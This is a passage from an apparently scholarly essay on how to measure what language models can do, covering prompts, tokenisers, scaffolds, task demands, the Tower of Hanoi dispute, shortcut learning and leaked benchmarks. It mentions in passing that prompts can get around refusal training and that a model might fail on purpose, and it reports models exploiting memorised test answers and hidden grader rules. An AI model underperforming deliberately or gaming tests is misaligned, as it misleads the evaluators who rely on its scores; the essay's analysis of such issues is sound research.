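Harding and Sharadin are aware of the danger. They write that the evidence is better the more queries the model tries, and they advise caution about any claim of ability where it tries only a narrow range. Fixing the test in advance also stops an evaluator from excluding embarrassing failures by hand, but the test itself can still exclude them. Suppose a model is poor at carrying and answers 61 to one wording of a sum and 71 to another. Because only the wording changed, the evaluator must record that the model wasn't trying to add, though it would be more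 natural to say that it tried and made a mistake. In the invented example, the test removes 340 of the model's 370 wrong answers and only 60 of its 630 right ones.

Something like this could happen with GPT-5.4 on the puzzles about people standing in a line. On the longest lines, its scores for two equivalent wordings differed by 29 points. If both wordings covered the same questions, the model answered at least 29% of them correctly under one wording and incorrectly under the other. Jiang and Zhai would count each of those as a failure, while the perturbation test would exclude them as cases where the model never tried.

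That seems too generous. Giving the same answer to the same question is part of being able to add or to reason about order, so it is a poor condition for counting failures. This criticism applies more to the test than to the definition, because Harding and Sharadin offer the test as only one way to decide what an output is directed at. An evaluator could look instead at whether the model refused, changed the subject or wrote out the steps of an addition before making a mistake.

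The idea of discarding outputs works best for refusals. Developers fine-tune models to decline harmful requests, but Harding and Sharadin give reasons to think that the underlying abilities survive: the fine-tuning changes the model little compared with its earlier training, further fine-tuning easily undoes it, and suitable prompts get around it. On their account, the fine-tuning makes a model try to write hate speech far less often, but mostly doesn't change what happens if it tries. An evaluator who counted each refusal as a failed attempt would badly underestimate the model's abilities.

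The same distinction separates two common prompting methods. Worked examples help get the model to try the intended task rather than another, while a chain of thought makes it more likely to succeed once it is trying.

### Cases the test cannot decide

Some pairs of abilities produce the same behaviour under all conditions. Harding and Sharadin mention really understanding a sentence and merely being sensitive to which words tend to occur together. If these two always led to the same outputs, an evaluator could not tell them apart by changing the input and would have to look inside the model. Even where behaviour does differ, it may be compatible with several explanations, and people know less about what goes on inside a language model than inside another person. Harding and Sharadin expect some disputes about whether a model is trying to end only when researchers intervene on its internal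 representations.

In other tasks, the evaluator has no irrelevant details to change. In translation, for example, almost any change to a sentence changes what the model has to translate. A related problem arises when the evaluator suspects that a model has memorised its answers, because nobody knows exactly how much a remembered question must be reworded before it becomes a new one.

The hardest case for the definition is a model that never tries. Suppose fine-tuning worked so well that no prompt could get a model to attempt hate speech. It would be natural to say that the developers had removed the ability, but the model might still succeed if it tried. The definition would then credit it with an ability that nobody could bring out. Philosophers have known the human version of this problem since the 1960s. Someone could be so nervous about dancing that she cannot even try, although she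 would dance well if she did.

Kittle (2023) argues in *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals* that this objection is so powerful because of how definitions based on trying are built. He was replying to Matthew Mandelkern and colleagues, whose amendment Harding and Sharadin say they could adopt. Under the amended definition, a person can do something if some action is practically available to her and she would typically do that thing if she tried that action. Harding and Sharadin treat an action as available to a language model to the extent that the model is likely to produce one of the texts that would count as performing it. A perfectly fine-tuned model gives those texts almost no probability, so it lacks the ability after all.

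The amendment gives the intuitive answer, but we then have to choose how probable an action must be to count as available. That probability also depends on the prompt and the sampling method.

### Where the model ends

All these definitions must separate the model from its background conditions. The core of a language model is a function that scores every possible next token. To hold a conversation, the model also needs a tokeniser, which cuts the user's text into tokens, and a sampling procedure, which uses the scores to pick the next token. A commercial chatbot adds hidden instructions, filters on inputs and outputs, and often tools such as a search engine.

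Harding and Sharadin identify the model with the core function alone and count everything else as background conditions. This includes the tokeniser, even though developers train the function with one particular tokeniser. An experiment by Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, shows that changing how text is split into tokens can affect a model's score. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, 1,000 additions and subtractions of ten-digit numbers. Its tokeniser groups digits in threes from the left, so 8492079913 becomes 849, 207, 991 and 3. The model got 36.5% of the answers right. When the researchers grouped the digits from the right, as people do with commas (8, 492, 079 and 913), it got 70.2% right, with no further training.

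If the model is only the core function, both scores belong to the same model, and the higher one is better evidence of what it can do. If the model includes the tokeniser, the experiment compared two systems, and the one people normally use scores 36.5%.

Harding and Sharadin suggest separating a model from its background conditions by taking what they call the fixed-point perspective. To the extent that evaluators hold a feature the same across all evaluations of a model, it makes sense to treat that feature as part of the model. They regard the choice as largely a convention, to be judged by its usefulness. Most evaluators never change the tokeniser, so under this rule it belonged to the model until researchers tried regrouping the digits. It then became a background condition, with the odd result that the model could do more although its parameters hadn't changed. That is tolerable in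 a convention, but anyone who makes a claim about a model's ability should say what the evaluators held fixed.

The distinction matters most for agents, which are models that use tools to work through a task in many steps. The software that runs the steps and provides the tools is called a scaffold. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of programming problems, changing the scaffold moved GPT-5's score by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%.

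A controlled comparison found a larger effect. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested five models with three scaffolds on GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that involves browsing the web and reading files. One scaffold let the model alternate freely between reasoning and acting. The other two made it plan first, and one of these also had it review its progress. On the harder questions, the accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 varied by 28 percentage points across scaffolds. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold, but the results went against this.

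The 28-point gap excludes runs affected by a software defect, and it falls to 14 points if those runs count as failures. The simplest scaffold, which did worst, also had different tools from the others, so the order of the steps may not explain the whole gap. Starace calls such scores "scaffold-conditional estimates", which is accurate whether the gap comes from planning, tools, or both.

Harding and Sharadin would usually treat a scaffold as a background condition, but they allow that a complicated enough scaffold amounts to a change in the architecture and creates a new model. They think fine-tuning also creates a new model. If very little fine-tuning is enough to bring out a skill, they take this as indirect evidence that the original model already had it.

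A model's score can also depend on the computing resources available during the test. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that one Claude model's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, differed by 6 percentage points between the tightest and the most generous resource limits, with nothing else changed. Raising the limits to about three times the benchmark's specification mostly prevented crashes, but the score hardly moved because the model would have failed most of the tasks that had crashed anyway. Above that level, the model began to succeed by methods that need a lot of memory, such as installing large software packages. Extra memory therefore removes an accident of the test at first and later makes the task easier, and the definition of an ability does not specify where one effect ends and the other begins.

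### Abilities in general and abilities on the job

Evaluators often care less about what a model could do under ideal conditions than about what it will do in a particular product. Harding and Sharadin therefore distinguish a generic ability from a deployment-specific one. To test for a deployment-specific ability, the evaluator uses queries like those the product will receive, holds fixed whatever its users cannot change, and considers only perturbations that could occur in use. In an ordinary chatbot, users can change little besides the prompt.

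A model can have either ability without the other. Suppose a developer adds a perfect filter to a chatbot, so that no harmful output reaches the user. The model keeps its generic ability to produce such output, but the chatbot as a whole lacks it. Anyone who obtains the model without the filter can use that ability.

The reverse case is Kevin, who has memorised his vases but lacks a general ability to detect Ming forgeries. An auctioneer could still employ him, as long as he had already seen every vase they dealt in. Similarly, a model that has memorised every question it will get in some product has the deployment-specific ability.

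The distinction also affects comparisons between models. Harding and Sharadin argue that testing two models with the same prompt may be unfair, because the prompt may suit one model and hinder the other. Firestone gave much the same reason for species-fair comparisons. Harding and Sharadin would search for the conditions under which each model does best, and the test of trying would exclude prompts that give the answer away. Epoch AI warns that people who adjust a scaffold to each model may end up tuning it to the benchmark, which makes the models hard to compare. It recommends a standard scaffold for ranking models and the best available product for finding out what the strongest models can do.

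### Capability relative to a protocol

Because performance depends so much on prompts, scaffolds and memory, some researchers drop the idea of an ability behind the scores. Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, defines capability as what an AI system can do under a stated evaluation protocol. He prefers to measure capability rather than intelligence because anyone can observe capability, and he makes no claims about the model's inner workings.

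Song, An and colleagues (2026), in *CreditAudit*, give this view a mathematical form. A protocol π includes the system prompt, the required answer format and any other instructions that shape the response. For a model m and a question x with the correct answer y, they write c(x, y; π) for the expected correctness of m's response under that protocol. Capability, they write, is "not a protocol-free constant". Since products change their prompts all the time, they propose to average over questions and over the protocols that a user might reasonably meet:

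Cap(m) = average over π of [average over (x, y) of c(x, y; π)]

This can differ a lot from Harding and Sharadin's verdict. Suppose a model gets 95% of additions right with one prompt and 50% with each of four others, and all five prompts are equally common. Harding and Sharadin would say that the model can add, provided the 95% is no coincidence, but its average accuracy is 59%. A company choosing software for its customers would want the average, while someone worried about what a determined user could get the model to do should look at the best case.

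The gap may be small in practice. When Song and colleagues varied the system prompt on three multiple-choice benchmarks, for example by asking for caution or brevity, the standard deviation of a model's score ranged from 0.63 to 2.63 percentage points. The evaluator's choice of definition hardly matters for harmless changes like these, but it matters a great deal for the scaffolds in Starace's experiment.

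On the protocol-relative view, a score can misrepresent a capability only through chance or measurement error. This is an advantage, but also the view's main weakness. If a model fails with one prompt and succeeds with another, the view implies that the two tests measured different capabilities, so the first didn't underestimate anything. Yet evaluators constantly talk as if tests could underestimate. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), which tested models with larger computing budgets but only one scaffold, calls its results a conservative lower bound on what such methods can achieve. Calling them a lower bound makes sense only if they are evidence of something beyond performance under that protocol.

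A second problem with defining a capability as giving correct answers under some protocol is that the definition includes coincidences. If a protocol instructs the model to output 57 and the correct sum happens to be 57, the model counts as having added correctly. Song and colleagues accept something close to this. They hold that we generally cannot tell from a correct answer whether the model generalised or remembered, so a score is evidence that the model exhibits a capability under the tested conditions but does not prove how it reached its answers.

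A strict version of the view also limits what anyone can learn from a test. In *Beyond Leaderboards*, Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues (2026) built a system for choosing a model for a specific business application, and designed it to refuse any comparison between values from different contexts. This caution was reasonable, because one change of configuration raised accuracy at classifying users' intentions by 4.6 points in one deployment, lowered it by 3.4 points in a second and had no effect in a third. But a customer in a new situation has no score to consult. The average that Song and colleagues propose applies a little more widely, though somebody must decide which protocols are reasonable. That decision resembles the one about fair testing conditions that the protocol-relative view seemed to avoid.

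Harding and Sharadin's view requires more effort and is easier to abuse, because an evaluator can always blame a failure on the conditions or say that the model wasn't trying. Perhaps for this reason, others have found their vocabulary easier to use than their definition. In *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) adopt Harding and Sharadin's distinction between the model and its background conditions and ask evaluators to report both, but their framework doesn't include a check on what an output was directed at.

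Two papers take positions in between. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines a capability as a stable pattern of performance across groups of questions that share the same kind of task, solution and answer format. By this definition, a model that can find a fact in one paragraph but can't combine facts from several would have a weakness in combining facts, rather than in "reading comprehension" generally. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) goes further and treats a capability as a hidden property of the system that explains and predicts its success across tasks. On this view, the system's performance on a task depends on how much of the capability it has and how much the task requires.

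Requiring a claim about a hidden property to make predictions answers the objection that it is unfalsifiable. Harding and Sharadin also judge an explanation by what it predicts for different circumstances, and the same test can be applied to the 400 discarded additions. If the model can add but wasn't trying on those sums, some other prompt should get it to try them, and it should then get about 95% right, unless they are harder than the rest. A score of 50% would mean that the evaluator had discarded evidence that the model can't add as well as claimed.

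## When a model fails at what it can do

Anyone can explain away a failure by saying that the model could have done better. To support such a claim, evaluators usually need an experiment that keeps the ability the same, changes something else, and turns the failure into a success. Millière and Rathkopf describe three causes of misleading failure in language models: demands that a test adds to the ability it is meant to measure, limits on computation, and interference between processes inside the network. (A model might also fail on purpose, but that matters mainly for decisions based on scores.)

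### Asking a model about grammar

English requires "Every child has studied" rather than "Every child have studied". To find out whether a model follows this rule, an evaluator can number the two sentences and ask which is better. But the model has to interpret the question, compare the sentences and give the result as a 1 or a 2, and none of this is part of the rule. The evaluator can avoid these task demands by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the two sentences.

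Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared the two methods on six models, from one with 80 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to versions of GPT-3.5. The models had to predict the last word of a sentence, choose between a plausible and an implausible ending ("The archer released the arrow" or "The archer released the interview"), judge single sentences, and pick the grammatical sentence from a pair. For each task, Hu and Levy read the probabilities directly and also tried three prompts that described the task.

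Reading the probabilities nearly always gave the best results. Prompts that were less like continuing the sentence gave results that agreed less with the probabilities. Most models also did better when the prompt showed both sentences of a pair than when it asked about one at a time.

The models had probably learned the grammar despite their lower prompted scores, because the same networks assigned higher probabilities to the grammatical sentences. The sentences in each pair differ only in the feature that makes one ungrammatical, so a model is unlikely to get pair after pair right by luck. Hu and Levy concluded that wrong answers to such prompts are not conclusive evidence that a model lacks a rule, although some earlier studies had treated them as conclusive.

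The linguist Roni Katzir argued in 2023 that language models have no gap between competence and performance: "when they fail it is their competence that is at fault". Hu and Levy take his reason to be that the parameters and the preceding text completely determine the next-token probabilities. A person who gets lost in a long sentence may recover with more time, but on this view a model cannot. The argument doesn't account for cases where a model's probabilities favour a sentence but the model, with the same parameters, rejects it when asked. Hu and Levy suggest treating the probabilities as the model's competence and its answers to prompts as its performance.

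In one exception from Hu and Levy's own data, GPT-3.5 was right on about 60% of Mandarin sentence pairs when scored by the probabilities it assigned, and 80% when prompted. Hu and Levy suspect that a model built mainly for English benefits from seeing some Chinese before the sentence it has to assess. If so, the supposedly purer measurement understated the model's ability here, and an evaluator can't assume in advance that either method is the right one.

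### Smaller models suffer more

Young children often fail a complicated version of a task but pass a simple one. In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) asked whether weaker language models do the same. They tested 13 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters on four abilities, using a more demanding and a less demanding test of each. For grammar and word prediction, the researchers asked the model a question in the more demanding test and measured the probabilities it assigned to words or sentences in the less demanding one. For puzzles about digit patterns and for trick questions, the model had to write out an answer in the more demanding test and choose between fixed answers in the less demanding one.

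The gap between the two versions generally shrank as models grew, and the effect was statistically significant for every ability except answering trick questions. The Pythia models mostly didn't show it. Hu and Frank also tested a model with 7 billion parameters at ten points in its training, on digit patterns and word prediction. The model did well on the less demanding tests earlier in training. When an ability seems to appear at a certain size or stage of training, part of what the model has gained may be the ability to cope with the test.

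A shrinking gap could be an artefact, because two scores that both approach 100% must also approach each other. Hu and Frank reduced this problem for the tasks scored as right or wrong by measuring the gap in log odds. If *p* is the accuracy, the log odds are

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

On this scale, going from 90% to 95% counts almost four times as much as going from 50% to 55%.

The trick questions show that an easier test can also be a worse one. In one of them, a chair and a coat together cost $13, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The quick answer for the coat's price is $3, but the right answer is $1.50. Hu and Frank scored the multiple-choice version by comparing the probabilities of the right answer and the quick one. The small models slightly favoured the right answer, but they much more strongly favoured odd answers that were neither. Their multiple-choice score therefore isn't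 evidence of a hidden ability, and they probably couldn't solve these problems.

### Information inside the network

Hu and Frank tested only models without fine-tuning. In *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (2024), He, Nie and colleagues compared three such models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, to versions that developers had trained to follow instructions. Besides using prompts and probabilities, they trained a probe to tell from the network's internal activations whether a sentence is acceptable.

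On syntax, the probe scored 97%, while the models scored 56.1% when asked, not much better than guessing. Instruction training barely changed the probe's scores, but it clearly improved the answers to questions about grammatical form. This suggests the models already had most of the information and the training helped them use it. On questions about meaning, such as whether a helmet or a cap can absorb shocks, scores were lower and instruction training narrowed the gap much less.

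A probe can succeed by exploiting quirks of the test sentences, so He and colleagues also trained it on random numbers in place of the activations. If the probe scored *r* on the random numbers, they corrected its real score as follows:

corrected score = probe score × (1 + (0.5 − *r*) / 0.5)

If *r* is 0.5, the score doesn't change. If *r* is 0.6, the correction takes away a fifth of it.

He and colleagues suggest that the probe could serve as a reliable ground truth for competence, but this claim is too strong. They trained the probe on sentences labelled as acceptable or unacceptable, while the models had to answer without any examples. The probe also shows only that the information is present, and the network may not use it. The control with random numbers doesn't address that problem. If competence is a capacity to meet a standard, 97% is closer to an upper limit on the models' competence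 than to a measurement of it.

In practice, evaluators also can't read activations or arbitrary probabilities unless the developer gives them access. OpenAI stopped providing such probabilities for one version of GPT-3.5 two days before a conference accepted Hu and Levy's paper.

### Trained people and untrained models

Reading probabilities doesn't prevent every misleading failure. In *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans*, Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2021) used that method on four versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Their sentences contained one clause inside another, as in "The keys that the man holds are red". The models almost always favoured "holds" over "hold" in such sentences. The researchers then added three words, as in "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are red". When the nouns were plural, singular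 and plural, as they are here, all four models did worse than chance on the inner verb.

A model that was guessing would be right half the time, so a score below chance means that something pushed the models towards the wrong verb, perhaps the plural nouns on either side of "man". People also find the inner verb harder than the outer one, but people tested on Italian sentences in an earlier experiment stayed above chance. Lakretz and colleagues took this difference as evidence that the models were worse at processing nested structure.

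Andrew Lampinen noticed that the people and the models had been tested under different conditions. As Millière and Rathkopf report, the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models were given each sentence with no introduction. Lampinen added a few examples to the prompt to make up for this. Language models then did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than any the people had seen.

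A few example sentences are very little material for learning how English verbs agree across nested clauses, and the models' success on deeper nesting makes it less likely that they copied a pattern from the examples. The people in the original experiment also needed practice. Millière mentions Lampinen's finding that even trained people were near chance on the first few difficult sentences. An evaluator who had tested only those sentences could have concluded that people cannot handle nested clauses.

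### The same model with more computation

Later language models clearly benefit from extra time, contrary to what Katzir's view implies. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model by Jonas Geiping and colleagues that can process its internal state repeatedly before it produces a word. The researchers gave it a sentence about somebody who was making small lamps by putting glow sticks in jars and had to get larger jars. The model had to fill in what had been too big. It assigned the higher probability to "jars" after a few rounds of processing, but to the correct answer, "glow sticks", after more rounds.

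The parameters and the sentence stayed the same, and the model wrote no intermediate steps that could have helped it. Its first answer therefore doesn't show that it couldn't solve the problem. A single switch between two options could be luck, but the model's scores on reasoning benchmarks also rose with the number of rounds.

Most reasoning models get extra computation by writing a longer chain of thought, and the same model can go from failure to success when evaluators allow it more tokens. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2025 that a larger token budget raised scores on difficult mathematics and science questions. Theory gives a reason to expect this. An ordinary transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, cannot solve many step-by-step problems in a single pass, but each token it writes gives it another pass. GPT-5.4's improvement on the line puzzle at high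 effort fits this pattern. (Whether an evaluator should excuse a failure that only a very large budget would prevent is a separate question.)

### Memorised answers that get in the way

In the cases so far, evaluators could bring out the ability by changing the test. Sometimes, though, the obstacle is inside the network. The best evidence for this comes from modular addition, in which sums wrap around as they do on a 12-hour clock, where 9 + 5 = 2.

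A small transformer trained on some of the possible sums can memorise the answers, which doesn't help it with sums it hasn't seen. With further training, it forms a general method. Neel Nanda and colleagues examined the inner workings of such a network and found that it can have the general method and still do badly on new sums, because the memorised answers continue to influence its output. Its accuracy on new sums improves later, in a "cleanup" phase, when training removes the memorised answers. Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found that even after training, a network may contain several methods for the same task, and these can interfere with one another.

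Tests of the network's answers alone would not have shown this, because during the period of interference they would have suggested that the network had only memorised. The case for a general ability depends on identifying the circuit that carries out the method. Millière and Rathkopf describe these results as coming from networks that learned one mathematical task. The results show that such interference can happen, but not how often it makes large language models fail.

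### The effect of the word "thinks"

Something like interference may affect performance on the false-belief test, a well-known test of social reasoning. In this test, one character puts an object somewhere and leaves, and a second character moves it. The person tested has to say where the first character will look for it. In the true-belief version, the first character stays and sees the object move, so the right answer is the new place.

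Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, tested 17 models with 192 versions of such stories. Each version had one of two endings, such as "John thinks the wine is in the" or "John goes to get the wine from the", and they compared the probabilities the model then assigned to the two places. The two endings call for the same answer but had very different effects. The table gives accuracy for three sizes of OLMo 2, a model with public training data, at the end of its main training.

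| Parameters | False belief, "goes to get" | False belief, "thinks" | True belief, "goes to get" | True belief, "thinks" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 4.2% | 56.2% | 100% | 68.8% |
| 13 billion | 54.2% | 93.8% | 89.6% | 18.8% |
| 32 billion | 83.3% | 97.9% | 75.0% | 35.4% |

False-belief stories alone are a poor test of social reasoning, because a model that always names the original place would get all of them right and every true-belief story wrong. The largest model gets a near-perfect score on the false-belief stories with "thinks". Its average across both kinds of story is more informative, since any fixed answer averages 50%. That average is about 67% with "thinks" and 79% with "goes to get". The model's 35.4% on true-belief stories with "thinks" understates what it can do, since it gets 75% of the same stories right with "goes to get". The 7-billion-parameter model averages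 52% with "goes to get", so there is little sign that it has a hidden ability.

The verb may matter so much because people tend to say "knows" when they consider a belief true, so "thinks" often suggests that it is false. Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that models learn this association from text, and that it can affect their answers more than the events of the story do. The verb seems to influence people too. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, analysed the answers of 613 people to the same stories and found a similar bias, no larger than that of many models. People were still better at taking account of who had seen the move, with an accuracy of about 83%, compared with 74.5% for the best of 41 models.

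Across the 17 models, larger models were more accurate on false beliefs but less accurate on true ones. Instruction training weakened the effect of the wording, while further training for reasoning strengthened it. The reasoning result calls for caution because Kouwenhoven and colleagues measured the probabilities straight after the story, so the reasoning models couldn't first write the chain of thought they were trained to use.

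To test whether the verb causes the effect, Kouwenhoven and colleagues took the average difference between the activations for the two endings and added it to, or subtracted it from, the activations of a 7-billion-parameter model. Subtracting the difference raised accuracy on true-belief stories and lowered accuracy on false-belief ones. This is good evidence that the verb drives the answers, but weaker evidence of a suppressed ability, because pushing the model towards the new place would have the same effects. A change that improved accuracy on both kinds of story would be more convincing.

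### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, researchers at Apple reported that reasoning models fail completely once a puzzle becomes complicated enough. Critics blamed the test. The dispute is a useful case because it involved several possible causes of failure, and some of the objections were better than others.

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested models on four puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks, the shortest solution has 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 5 disks take 31 moves, 8 take 255 and 10 take 1,023. The models had to list every move, and a program checked the list.

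On easy puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better at medium difficulty, but on harder puzzles the accuracy of both kinds fell to almost zero. On the Tower of Hanoi, this happened at around eight disks. As the puzzles neared the difficulty at which the reasoning models failed, these models wrote shorter chains of thought, although most had plenty of their token budget left. Putting the solution method in the prompt didn't help.

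Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which he wrote largely with Anthropic's model Claude Opus, objected that the models had run into limits on the length of their answers. A move takes about 10 tokens, so the full list for *n* disks takes roughly

10 × (2ⁿ − 1) tokens

A twelve-disk puzzle needs about 41,000 tokens, within the 64,000 that Shojaee and colleagues allowed, but a thirteen-disk puzzle needs about 82,000. The original experiment included puzzles over this limit, and the revised paper leaves out the larger ones.

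The limit cannot explain the failures at eight disks, where the list takes only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen acknowledged this and suggested that models cut their answers short by choice. He cited a replication in which a model wrote that the pattern continued and that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long. Stopping early doesn't show that a model cannot finish. But it leaves a correct, incomplete list, whereas Shojaee and colleagues found wrong moves, typically around move 40 of the 255.

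Perhaps the models could work out the right moves but made occasional slips. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time would solve five disks about 73% of the time but eight disks only about 8% of the time, since one wrong move ruins the answer. Shojaee and colleagues tested whether random sampling caused the slips by making DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, always pick the most probable token. It still failed at eight disks, and did slightly worse than with random sampling. Unlucky sampling therefore doesn't explain the failure, though other kinds of slips still might.

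However, a constant rate of slips doesn't fit the other results. If the first error typically comes at around move 40, the model makes a mistake on roughly one move in 40. At that rate, it should finish the 31 moves for five disks less than half the time, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved that puzzle almost every time. It also made over 100 correct moves with 10 disks but fewer than 50 with 12. Puzzle size seems to have affected how reliably the model made each move.

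Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. They nearly always succeeded, in under 5,000 tokens, though he admitted that he had run too few trials for firm statistics. The result shows that the models had some grasp of the method, although the program is a standard exercise that they had probably seen in training. It doesn't show that they could carry out the method, which is a different ability and the one that failed at eight disks when Shojaee and colleagues tested it.

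The objection about the River Crossing puzzle was stronger. In this puzzle, pairs, each made up of an actor and their agent, have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. If the boat holds three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, yet Shojaee and colleagues had marked models wrong for not finding one. They later removed these items, but pointed out that the impossible items cannot account for the whole result, because the models had mostly failed from three pairs on, and the three-pair puzzle can be solved in 11 moves.

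Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated both experiments with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time and gave the model the current position before each request. The model no longer had to write long answers and had no reason to abbreviate, but it still began to fail at about eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse and often moved disks back and forth without making progress.

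In the rerun of River Crossing, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved solvable versions with as many as 100 pairs and a boat for four. It struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where far fewer sequences of moves lead to a solution. Solution length is therefore a poor guide to how hard a puzzle is for a model. The rerun is also good evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro doesn't have the general inability to plan under constraints that the original results suggested. The Tower of Hanoi results held up better. Neither answer length nor impossible items explain them, and the simplest remaining explanation is that these models could not reliably carry out a long procedure by hand.

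All the models in the dispute date from 2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones have since replaced them, so eight disks is not a limit for current models. GPT-5.4's results on the line puzzle are more recent, but that puzzle has a shortcut, while the Tower of Hanoi requires every move. The model did much better on one wording of the longest puzzles than on the other, and length alone cannot explain the difference because the lines were equally long in both.

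## When a model succeeds without the ability

A high score can mislead as much as a low one. A model that solves the line puzzle from a single fact is using a shortcut, a method that gives right answers only because of accidental regularities in the test.

A model can succeed without the ability by exploiting regularities in the questions, by having seen the answers during training, or by passing the grading program without doing the task. Evaluators check for these in different ways, and a check that catches one can easily miss the others.

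### Right answers from word overlap

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) is the best-known demonstration of a shortcut in language models. The task was to judge whether one sentence implies another. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge". A model could get this right by working out who paid whom, or by noticing that every word of the second sentence appears in the first. But a model that relied on matching words would wrongly judge that "The actor was paid by the judge" also implies "The actor paid the judge".

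McCoy and colleagues suspected that models had learned three rules of this kind:

- Accept any hypothesis made up entirely of words from the premise. By this rule, "The doctor was paid by the actor" implies "The doctor paid the actor".
- Accept any unbroken string of words from the premise. By this rule, "The doctor near the actor danced" implies "The actor danced".
- Accept any complete clause or phrase from the premise. By this rule, "If the artist slept, the actor ran" implies "The artist slept".

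The rules are wrong, but they worked well on MNLI, the dataset developers commonly used to train and test such models. Among its training examples, 2,158 fitted the first rule and 261 contradicted it, so a model that followed the rule would have been right about 89% of the time where it applied. About half of the 261 exceptions had "not" or a similar word in the premise but not the hypothesis, and a model could handle those by learning an extra rule for negation.

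The researchers then wrote templates and used them to generate 30,000 new items, called HANS. The rules give the right answer for half of the items and the wrong answer for the rest. They tested four models, including BERT, one of the best at the time, which scored about 84% on MNLI. All four were nearly always right on the HANS items where the rules worked, but on the others their accuracy was below 10% in most cases, although guessing would have given 50%.

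The models' average over all the HANS items would have been close to 50%, which looks like guessing, even though they were following a definite policy. People also found HANS difficult, but crowd workers scored about the same on items where the hypothesis followed from the premise (75%) as on items where it didn't (77%), so the word-overlap rules probably didn't cause their mistakes.

When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 examples like those in HANS to the training data, most of the models did very well on HANS. But a model could also learn a new shortcut from the added examples. In one experiment, these included many passive premises that didn't imply the hypothesis and none that did. BERT then misjudged every passive premise that did imply the hypothesis, probably because it had learned that passive premises never do.

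These models are now of historical interest. The method is still useful because the evaluator starts with a specific guess about the shortcut and looks for questions where the shortcut and the real ability would lead to different answers. An evaluator who hasn't thought of the right shortcut will not write those questions.

### Answers in the training data

A model that has memorised a test's answers can pass without the ability the test is meant to measure. In 2023, Emre Kıcıman and colleagues reported that language models were highly accurate on a dataset of 108 pairs of variables, where the task is to say which variable in each pair causes the other. According to the survey *Emerging Synergies in Causality and Deep Generative Models* (2023), they tested whether GPT-3.5 had memorised the dataset by giving it the first columns of the table, including the row number and the names of the variables,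 and asking for the rest. The model filled in 58% of the remaining cells correctly, and 19% of the rows without any error.

GPT-3.5 had therefore very likely seen the dataset in training, but the test doesn't show how many of its right answers came from memory. It might have remembered which variable was the cause but not the rest of the row, or recited a row whose question it could have answered anyway. Many ordinary texts explain that altitude affects temperature, and a model that has learned this from them knows a causal fact, even if it has also seen the dataset.

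*Causal Parrots* (2023) raises a different problem, which would remain even if no model had ever seen the dataset. High accuracy on these pairs does not show that a model can infer causes, especially when it answers without using the data, because it can recognise the variables' names and rely on what people have written about them. This differs from memorising the answer key, which would make the score worthless as evidence of any causal ability. A model that remembers that altitude affects temperature has a real ability, but not the ability to discover causes from measurements.

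### Leaked tests in recent models

Recent models show much clearer signs of having seen the tests. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested two Chinese models on 89 coding tasks and on versions of them with altered requirements or starting code. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 75.8% of the original tasks and 62.5% of the altered ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro's score fell from 83.8% to 68.0%.

Some of these changes were as small as requiring lowercase filenames, so the altered tasks probably weren't much harder. But the drop in accuracy alone can't rule that out. The best comparison would be a model known never to have seen the originals. If its score also fell by 13 to 16 points, the alterations would explain the drop.

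What a model writes while it works can be more direct evidence. In one Terminal-Bench 4.0 task, the model has to write four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale. The hidden tests check that each voice stays within a set range, which the instructions don't mention. When researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it included all four ranges. This example is weaker than it looks, because harmony textbooks give conventional ranges for the four voices. An automatic judge also found possible mentions of such hidden rules in K3.1 Pro's normal work on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for the earlier Kimi K3.

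An earlier study by Schaeffer and Räuker, which *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* partly repeats, has a more convincing result. They edited a task to contradict a hidden rule, and Kimi K3.1 kept applying the hidden rule. Good general knowledge could lead a model to guess an unstated requirement, but it wouldn't explain why the model ignores a stated one.

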